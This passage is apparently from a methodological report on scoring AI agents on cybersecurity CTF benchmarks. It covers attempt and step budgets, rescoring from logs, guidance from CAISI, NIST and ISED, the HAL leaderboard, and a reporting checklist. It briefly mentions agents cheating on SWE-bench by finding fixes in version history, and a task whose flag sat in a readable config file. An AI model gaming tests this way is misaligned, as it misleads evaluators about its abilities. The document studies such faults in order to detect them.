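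The number of attempts probably matters most. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would solve 97% of them within five attempts. The step limit matters less. Cutting it from 30 to 10 reduced the number of challenges that Turtayev and colleagues' agent solved from 81 to 77.

Dividing both results by the original 100 challenges would give scores of 81% and 73%, but the gap would mostly reflect how many challenges each evaluator had left out.

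### What raw data can correct

Evaluators can correct for a difference in settings if their logs already contain the result they would have got under the other setting. This works for a smaller k or a lower token limit, but a larger k or a higher limit requires new runs.

Evaluators can also change how they grade answers. Mayoral-Vilches tested Kolibri-1, an open model, on Cybench's 171 subtasks. The model got four right under the benchmark's usual method of extracting answers from its text, and nine under a different method applied to the same logs.

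McFadyen and colleagues rescored some of their non-security tests by counting only the first or last submission in each attempt. This lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro. Such corrections are approximate because an agent that knew it had only one submission might have checked its answer more carefully.

Logs can't show how an agent would have performed with a different scaffold, which could change its actions from the first step, or on a challenge it never tried. Contamination can be partly corrected for, since logs show online lookups but often not what came from the model's training data.

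### Published guidance

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets and use matched budgets when comparing generations of models. They also recommend that evaluators document the rules for submissions and feedback, and whether the budget went to one long attempt or several short ones, and justify these choices by the purpose of the test. They consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as it does for a CTF flag.

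CAISI's advice focuses on the logs. Hamin and Edelman ask evaluators to search them for cheating and to share them or, if they can't, to share the settings and the method of review. Their example is SWE-bench, where agents could find a bug's fix in the project's version history. Because the leaderboard's logs were public, other people could check how much this had affected the results. Hamin and Edelman also want benchmark developers to specify whether agents may use the internet and which rules the prompt should contain.

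CAISI has also drafted broader voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results for both language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from January 30 to March 31, 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to this draft in July. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a separate draft about uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

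For tests of agents, the International Network refers readers to other work, including *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) by Zhu and colleagues. Its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, meant mainly for people who build benchmarks, covers whether a task requires the skill it is meant to test, whether the grader's result matches real success, and whether the builders report known weaknesses. CAISI once accidentally ran a Cybench environment that would fail the first check because the flag was in a readable configuration file.

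In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. Conflicts of interest are common in CTF evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mayoral-Vilches's company all test their own models.

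### Where the guidance disagrees

Recommendations differ on how much to publish. Hamin and Edelman favour sharing logs because outsiders can then find mistakes. ISED also favours openness by default, but recommends withholding a large part of the test set and any details that would help attackers. For CTFs, the two recommendations conflict directly, because the log of a successful attempt usually contains both the flag and a working attack.

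Both sides accept compromises. Hamin and Edelman suggest sharing logs for a representative subset of tasks, and ISED suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies than to the public. CTF evaluators could also publish a table that identifies each challenge only by number and lists the outcome and token use of every attempt. Readers could then recalculate the scores without seeing any solutions.

Researchers also disagree about the right budget. McFadyen and colleagues want a wide range of budgets. The International Network asks evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Mayoral-Vilches defends a single small budget because other people can reproduce the result, which he describes as a floor. Such a budget suits his purpose of ranking small models, but not deciding whether to release a model.

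### One harness for every model

Mismatched settings are less of a problem if one group runs all the models. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) does this with a shared harness, the software that starts the agents, runs the tasks and collects the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Kapoor and Stroebl also published all the logs, so other researchers can reuse the data, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) does.

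HAL lists costs beside scores. On its Cybench page, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved 20% of the challenges, but o1-preview cost $117.89 and Claude cost $12.90. GPT-4.5 cost the most, $265.89, and solved only 17.5%. Readers can update the costs by entering different token prices, so the comparison can stay useful after a price cut.

The Cybench results are out of date. As of July 2025, the page listed nine agents, and the newest model was from that February. The best score was 25%, whereas Anthropic reported 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. Kapoor and Stroebl's October 2025 paper describes tests in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, but not security.

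Even in mid-2025, the ranking was uncertain. Seven of the nine agents had only one run, and the leader's score of 25% has a 95% Wilson interval of 14% to 40%.

A shared harness also doesn't make results comparable with those from elsewhere. o1-preview solved four of the 40 challenges in the original Cybench tests and eight on HAL. The leaderboard page gives no step or token limit, so readers can't tell whether the higher score came from more time, a better scaffold or chance.

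### Identical or tuned settings

Identical settings may suit some models better than others. Mayoral-Vilches used the same scaffold and five-step limit for every model. Under the usual grading method, Kolibri-1 got four subtasks right and 50 wrong, and left 117 unanswered when its steps ran out. In 41 of the 50 wrong answers, the scaffold had picked up the word "answer" in the model's running commentary and treated what followed as its final answer. Kolibri-1 might have scored considerably higher with a scaffold designed for it.

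It isn't always clear which settings count as identical across models. McFadyen and colleagues set reasoning effort to "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and no common scale shows whether these are equivalent. Choosing the highest setting for every model isn't neutral either, since Kapoor and Stroebl found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

Tuning the settings for each model gives a better estimate of what it can do, but the comparison also measures how much work went into the tuning. If a company spends five weeks on the scaffold for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, some of the gap between their scores will come from the extra work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about AISI's work, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would help, or how much improvement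 each unit of effort would bring.

The International Network suggests using two to five items for early experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. It describes these percentages as a rule of thumb. On Cybench, they would leave only 8 to 12 challenges for the final score. If an agent solved 5 of 10, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points. Evaluators with a small CTF set might do better to tune on one benchmark and report results on another.

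A fairer comparison of tuned models would give each one the same amount of tuning, such as ten trial configurations on the same practice challenges. If the evaluator also reported scores with default settings, readers could see how much of each result came from tuning. The drawback is having to run the final test twice.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators testing models against safety thresholds use the same protocol for every model or explicitly account for differences. That makes sense for measuring how much a model has improved on its predecessor, but tuned settings seem better for deciding whether it has crossed a threshold.

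### A checklist for reports

Together, these sources ask for most of what a reader needs to judge a CTF score:

| What to state | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the test and the kind of user or attacker it represents | ISED |
| What the challenges are, when they were created and whether they are public | ISED |
| The model version, provider, code version and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort | International Network |
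| Whether the model's safeguards were on | International Network |
| Scores over a range of budgets | McFadyen and colleagues |
| The rules for submissions and feedback | McFadyen and colleagues |
| The number of attempts per challenge and how the score combines them | International Network |
| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty | ISED; International Network |
| The run settings, including internet access, if the logs are not public | Hamin and Edelman |
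| How the evaluator checked the logs for cheating and other faults | Hamin and Edelman |
| What the evaluator changed during tuning, why, and how it affected the results | International Network |
| The evaluator's relationship with the model's developer | ISED |
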